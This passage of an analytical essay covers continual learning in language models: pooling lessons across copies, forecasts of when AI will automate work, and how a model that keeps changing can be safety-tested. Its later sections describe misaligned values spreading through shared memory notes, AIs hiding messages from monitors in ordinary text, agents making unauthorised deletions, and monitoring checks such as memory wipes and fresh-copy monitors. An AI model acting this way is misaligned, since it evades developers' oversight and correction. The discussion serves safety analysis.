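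One experiment provides some evidence against this argument. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer on complete records of other programs improving at small games by trial and error, a method called algorithm distillation. When the transformer then played an unfamiliar game of the same kind, it improved over successive attempts with its weights unchanged. So a model can pick up some of the process of learning from examples of it. But the games were tiny, and all the progress had to fit in the context. The experiment provides little evidence about the kind of learning Byrnes's argument is about, which continues for years and builds new ideas on earlier ones.

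Supporters of language models can also answer that the models no longer gain abilities only by imitation. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for doing better on its tenth attempt than on its first, even if no one has written down how to do that. This answer is reasonable, but it needs a demonstration on long, unfamiliar work.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agrees with Byrnes that the weights have to keep changing. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it always needs updating. Sutton considers language models about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network. The claim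 about forgetting needs more evidence, because the main published tests of that method address a different problem, networks' gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new.

Preventing forgetting would not be enough for human-level learning. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system with that ability would have to gather its own training data from ordinary experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Researchers currently do both. A new employee might notice that clients keep asking the same question and decide to find out why. A larger memory or a safer way of updating the model would not give it that ability.

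### What would count as refutation

By Patel's own test, he would be wrong about notes if an AI editor with fixed weights understood his preferences after six months as well as a human editor did. A few impressive edits wouldn't be enough, since he already accepts that models do many tasks fairly well. Amodei and Mowshowitz would have to concede part of their argument if models beat professionals at almost every self-contained task and had full access to a company's records, but still needed people to run whole jobs after several years. Amodei guessed that the editor was one to three years away, so early 2029 is a fair time to judge his prediction.

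Slow adoption by firms would be weak evidence for either side, because Patel attributes it to missing abilities and Amodei attributes part of it to legal checks, security reviews and the effort of persuading managers. Byrnes's view is easier to refute. One frozen model that kept improving at an unfamiliar, difficult subject for months, using only its own notes, would be a strong counterexample.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than another year of product releases. For six months, a production company could give the same footage and feedback to a new human editor and three copies of one model. One copy would lose its memory every week, another would keep notes, and the third would keep notes and have its weights trained on the feedback. Judges would rate the edits each month without knowing who made them.

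If the copy with notes kept up with the human editor, Patel's third premise would be false for this job. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the copy with changing weights kept improving, he would be right that the learning has to happen in the weights. If both stopped improving early, Sutskever's explanation would look best, because the model could store what it learned but still learned too little from each correction.

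## What would follow if deployed models kept learning

A human editor who improves over six months helps only one production company. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that a model able to learn on the job would have a much larger effect, because its copies could "amalgamate their learnings". A single model would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. Patel thought it might quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, even if researchers never improved its algorithms again. The model would improve by doing ordinary work, unlike in the more familiar scenario where AI speeds up its own progress by doing AI research.

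For this to happen, each copy has to extract lessons from its work, and the developer has to merge the lessons of many copies without degrading them. The lessons also have to be useful in other jobs, and customers have to let the developer share them. Experiments have tested parts of this, mostly on a small scale.

### Whether copies can pool what they learn

Models can extract lessons when the feedback is clear, as Claude Opus 5 did when it received the right answer after every database question. At work, feedback is rarer and luck plays a larger part in the outcome. Fable 5's rule about pausing between button presses in *Pokémon Red* was based on a single success.

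Pooling results from many copies would help with this problem. Suppose a new way of doing a task raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 3,200 attempts, half with each method. An agent that makes ten attempts a day would need most of a year, while a thousand copies would need about eight hours. The developer could clearly see patterns too faint for any one copy to notice, provided someone or something records which attempts succeeded.

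Merging the lessons is harder. When several Claude agents wrote contract terms into one shared table, they overwrote one another's entries. Weight updates can also interfere. Suppose N copies each learn a different lesson and the developer adds all their weight changes to one model. Let r be the typical side effect of one lesson's update on another lesson, as a fraction of the update's effect on its own lesson. If side effects are as likely to push one way as the other, they partly cancel, and the total disturbance to each lesson is about

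$$r\sqrt{N}$$

If r is 1%, the disturbance from 10,000 copies is as large as the lesson itself. If all the side effects push the same way, 100 copies are enough. Averaging the changes instead of adding them wouldn't help, because a lesson that only one copy had learned would shrink to 1/N of its strength.

A developer can largely avoid this by training one model on everyone's material together, as in ordinary training. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes such a proposal from the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and send what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them in batches. That seems feasible, but each round would be a training run and would, as usual, need to replay old material. In the experiment Lorica describes, only two users shared the learner.

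There is less evidence that lessons transfer between jobs. In the tests by Bertsch and colleagues, extra examples helped mainly when they resembled the question, and in those by Ghosh and colleagues, fine-tuning's advantage didn't extend to related languages. Patel's point about company-specific skills also counts against wide transfer, since knowing how one laboratory prepares its slides is of little use to an accountant. Copies might learn more general skills, such as how to find out quickly what matters in a new workplace. That would be far more valuable, but it would have to be shown on real work.

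Confidentiality limits how much copies can pool what they learn, even if everything else works. A copy at a law firm might learn a quicter way to file a document, which any firm could use, and the lowest offer a client will accept, which nobody else may see. Software could try to filter out private lessons, but many useful lessons include private details, and some firms would refuse to allow any training on their work. A firm can share notes among its own agents and nobody else, and a bank with 500 copies at work would still gain a lot from this. With weight updates, the developer needs permission beforehand, because nobody has a dependable way to remove one fact afterwards.

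### How much faster a pooled model would learn

Even if most lessons fail one of these requirements, the number of copies could make up for it. Suppose copies extract half of the available lessons, 80% of those survive merging, 20% of the survivors are useful to a given other copy, and customers allow the developer to share 30% of those. Only 2.4% of lessons would reach that copy, but with a million copies, each one would still benefit from 24,000 times its own experience.

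The value of that experience depends on how well the model learns. Under the error formula used earlier for Sutskever's argument, 24,000 times as many examples cut errors 155-fold when the exponent b is 0.5 but only 2.7-fold when b is 0.1. All these numbers are invented, but they suggest that pooling would improve a good learner greatly and a poor one only moderately.

Returns would also diminish within each job. If a problem comes up once in every thousand copy-months, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of meeting it within a month, and ten thousand are almost certain to. A million copies would meet far rarer problems, but the solutions would seldom be needed. In some jobs, though, the rare problems may matter most, because an employer can't remove the human supervisor until the AI can handle them too.

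In his reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt accepts that a model able to learn on the job might improve very fast, unless each lesson takes an enormous amount of computation. He puts a human brain's lifetime computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations and expects training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If an AI learned as efficiently as the best humans and used no more computation than a brain, existing hardware would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Progress would be slower only if the AI learned less from each example or used more computation to do so. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, which would make Patel's route to superintelligence the later of the two.

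### Gradual gains and competitors who catch up

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested that the first company to solve continual learning would win outright. Patel agrees that this would be true if a complete solution appeared suddenly, but *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that the first version will be partial and that competitors will learn how it works by using it.

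Patel supports this with examples of earlier advantages that were expected to compound. Companies with more chat users were expected to collect better data and pull ahead, as were the first companies to use models to generate training data. Instead, the leading companies kept overtaking one another. Patel isn't sure why, but suggests as possible reasons that staff move between companies, rumours spread and competitors reverse-engineer each other's products.

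The record is good evidence that methods spread quickly, but weaker evidence about accumulated experience, which a competitor can't copy by inspecting a product. If two companies use the same method but one has had a hundred million copies at work for a year, the other still has to collect that year of experience. Chat logs may have given little advantage because most contain few lessons. Patel expects learning from work to be the main source of improvement after AGI, so by his own account this experience should be much more valuable than chat logs.

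Two things could still keep the lead small. Because returns diminish, a competitor with a tenth as many copies would learn most of the common lessons. Customers might also own what their agents learned, especially if it is stored in files they can hand to another company's model.

### The overhang argument

In AI forecasting, an overhang is unused ability that one missing piece could release. The early 2026 forum essay on a continual learning overhang argues that language models have such ability in their weights and contexts, and that the missing piece is a connection between the two. Based on Google's research on Titans and Hope, the essay suggests that this connection may be closer than most people assume. If the methods work at scale and no other major obstacle appears, general AI could arrive sooner than expected.

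The author compares continual learning to reinforcement learning on reasoning, which many people credit for the faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024. Continual learning could bring a similar acceleration by letting models work for weeks without repeatedly summarising what they have done. Its first uses would probably be updates that many customers share, such as recent news, or a version of a model trained on one large company's documents.

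The evidence that deployed models will soon keep learning is thin. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, though the team also adapted an existing model with 8 billion. A method that works at that size can fail or cost too much in a model hundreds of times larger.

The size of the overhang is also uncertain. By the earlier bound, removing the share m of an agent's errors that come from memory multiplies its time horizon by 1/(1 − m). At METR's doubling time of 89 days, this is equivalent to skipping ahead by

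$$89 \times \log_2\frac{1}{1-m}\ \text{days}$$

That is about one month if m is 1/5, three months if m is 1/2, and ten months if m is 9/10. Memory would shorten timelines by much more than this only if it also sped up progress itself, as pooled learning might.

The lower values of m look more likely for the tasks METR uses. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) raises the possibility that these tasks were in effect selected for needing little memory. If so, memory would matter more for a year-long job than for these tasks, and METR's measurements wouldn't show the difference.

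### How forecasts account for memory

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-2 "never finishes learning". From January 2027, OpenBrain updates the model's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. Most of this training uses artificial tasks such as video games, coding challenges and research problems, so little of the model's continual learning comes from customers' jobs.

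In the March 2027 section of AI 2027, agents begin storing memories as bundles of vectors instead of written notes. Some of these memory banks last for one task, while others are shared by all the agents that work for one person, one company or one type of job. According to AI 2027, a token carries only about 17 bits, while the vectors inside a model contain thousands of numbers, so passing vectors along could transmit over a thousand times more information. A bank shared by job type would pool learning across companies, which would directly raise the confidentiality problem.

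In the scenario, memory is one of two breakthroughs that produce Agent-3, which codes better than any human. But the forecast that such a coder could arrive in early 2027 rests mainly on extending the trend in METR's time horizons and estimating how far METR's tasks differ from real work. Memory makes the scenario concrete, though the calculation has no separate term for it.

In a reply to Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments, Kokotajlo imagined developers adding another round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real jobs. Better methods would replace this clumsy one once AI had accelerated research. His account therefore treats learning on the job as partly a result of rapid progress, whereas Patel's treats it as a prerequisite.

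AI Futures Project's later forecasts rely even more on trends. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first reason listed in the version on GreaterWrong is the switch to METR's new time horizon measurements.

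*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combines three trends: time horizons, the leading company's revenue, and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

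$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21\ \text{months}$$

Counted from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. Better memory could affect this estimate only by changing the formula's inputs. If it shortened the doubling time to four months, the wait would be 17 months. If the lack of lasting memory kept uplift from ever passing 10, the trend would stall before reaching 20, and the formula would not predict the stall.

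Today's uplift is poorly known. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April 2026 survey. The wait is about 33 months if today's uplift is 1.2 and about 13 months if it is 4, so this uncertainty alone could hide any effect of memory. Lifland and Halstead describe other possible bottlenecks, including training data and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), but don't adjust their forecasts for memory.

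| Forecast | How memory enters |
|---|---|
| Patel's 2025 essays | A separate milestone that AI must reach before it can do whole jobs |
| The forum essay on the overhang | A separate breakthrough that could bring general AI sooner, with no date |
| Kokotajlo's reply to Patel | A separate milestone that comes soon after automated coding |
| *AI 2027*, the story | Daily weight updates in January 2027 and vector memory in March |
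| *AI 2027*, the date of a superhuman coder | Absorbed in METR's trend |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Absorbed in time horizons, revenue and coding uplift |

Forecasters can reasonably treat memory as part of an overall trend while it improves at about the same pace as before. Past growth in time horizons and revenue already includes the effects of longer contexts, better notes and developers' other improvements. A trend would mislead if memory suddenly improved much faster, or if future tasks needed a kind of memory that past ones didn't. The August update estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, even though no developer is known to have released a model that learns like Agent-2. This is mild evidence that progress so far hasn't depended on that kind of learning.

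### Testing a model that goes on changing

Safety testing before release relies on the deployed model behaving like the tested one. An agent's behaviour depends on its memory as well as its weights, so it can change after testing even if the weights don't. For example, a test with an empty notes folder may not show how the agent will behave once it has accumulated notes.

Testing a model with a full memory store is only a partial solution. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that a developer could fill the store with realistic material but couldn't easily reproduce the history of a real one. Over millions of sessions, agents keep some notes, copy others and delete the rest, and the notes that remain may be the ones that tend to get copied.

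Suppose an agent writes a harmful note in one session out of every million. A test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 1% chance of catching such a note. Ten million sessions after release would produce about ten. If every session had its own memory, each note would do limited damage. In a shared memory, one note could influence every later session, and it would spread if agents that read it wrote more than one new copy on average.

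In a May 2025 essay, Redwood Research worried most about notes that express goals. In its example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a message encouraging later copies to care about this too. A goal that includes influencing later copies is more likely to spread than one that doesn't. Redwood called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples at the time.

Herd argues that new beliefs can change how a model applies its goals even if the goals stay the same, so the argument doesn't require any intention to spread. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian without caring more about animals than before. Likewise, an AI trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that AI agents are a type of person, and then apply those goals very differently. It would be hard to block such conclusions without also blocking useful ones,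 since an agent learns both in the same way. Herd adds that an agent reflecting on its own values might make them more consistent, which could turn out well or badly. The overhang essay makes a similar point about weights, which is that if training changes what a model counts as harm, it may no longer refuse the same requests.

Herd's evidence for changing values is anecdotal. Some users reported chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and he mentions speculation that ChatGPT's memory feature made this more common. He had not tried to reproduce the reports. He pointed out that researchers could study the question now by giving current agents a memory and watching their stated beliefs in simple text-based worlds.

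Controlled experiments have measured narrower changes in behaviour with the weights fixed. Agents made unauthorised deletions in Wang and colleagues' email test, and memory systems recorded claims from web pages as the user's approval. These agents had lost an instruction or misjudged who had given one, which doesn't show that their goals had changed. An outsider who can get text into an agent's memory can also plant false memories that affect sessions much later.

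### Inspecting notes and inspecting weights

Written notes make such problems easier to find and fix. After a bad decision, a developer can look up what the agent read, correct the entry and run the task again, as Anthropic did with the false note about Mt. Moon. If the model learned the error through a change in its weights, there is no separate entry to correct. Researchers can test the new model and study parts of its internal workings, but they can't yet identify everything it learned from a night of training.

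Even readable notes are not easy to supervise. At 20,000 tokens an hour, a person would need about 21,000 hours, or ten working years, to read a store of 420 million tokens, so other models would do most of the checking. A note can also have effects that aren't apparent from its words, and Redwood Research warns that AIs might hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

Vector memories like those in *AI 2027* fall between notes and weights because people can't read them but can remove them. In the scenario, supervisors have Agent-3 do an experiment, wipe its memory, and ask again with a different description of the purpose. They also show it the same plan twice, once as its own company's work and once as a competitor's. If the answers differ, they investigate. These checks work because the memory is separate from the model, and they would be much harder if the first experiment had already changed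 the weights.

Redwood Research suggests similar checks for real systems. A fresh copy of the model, without access to the shared memory, could monitor what the other copies do. It would not have read their bad notes, but it also might not understand why an action made sense, and running it would cost extra. The developer could also ask a fresh copy to search the memory for suspicious patterns, or could repeat the safety tests at intervals. Redwood Research thinks these checks could remove much of the risk without greatly reducing what the agents can do, though it has not measured either effect.

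Keeping separate memories for different customers would protect confidential information and stop a bad note from spreading everywhere, but it would lose most of the benefit of pooled learning. The most reliable remedy is to restore the model and its memory to an earlier state, which erases more the longer the system has been learning. Losing a week of notes is a nuisance, but a reset after two years could remove most of what made the system useful, so a company would have a strong reason to put it off.
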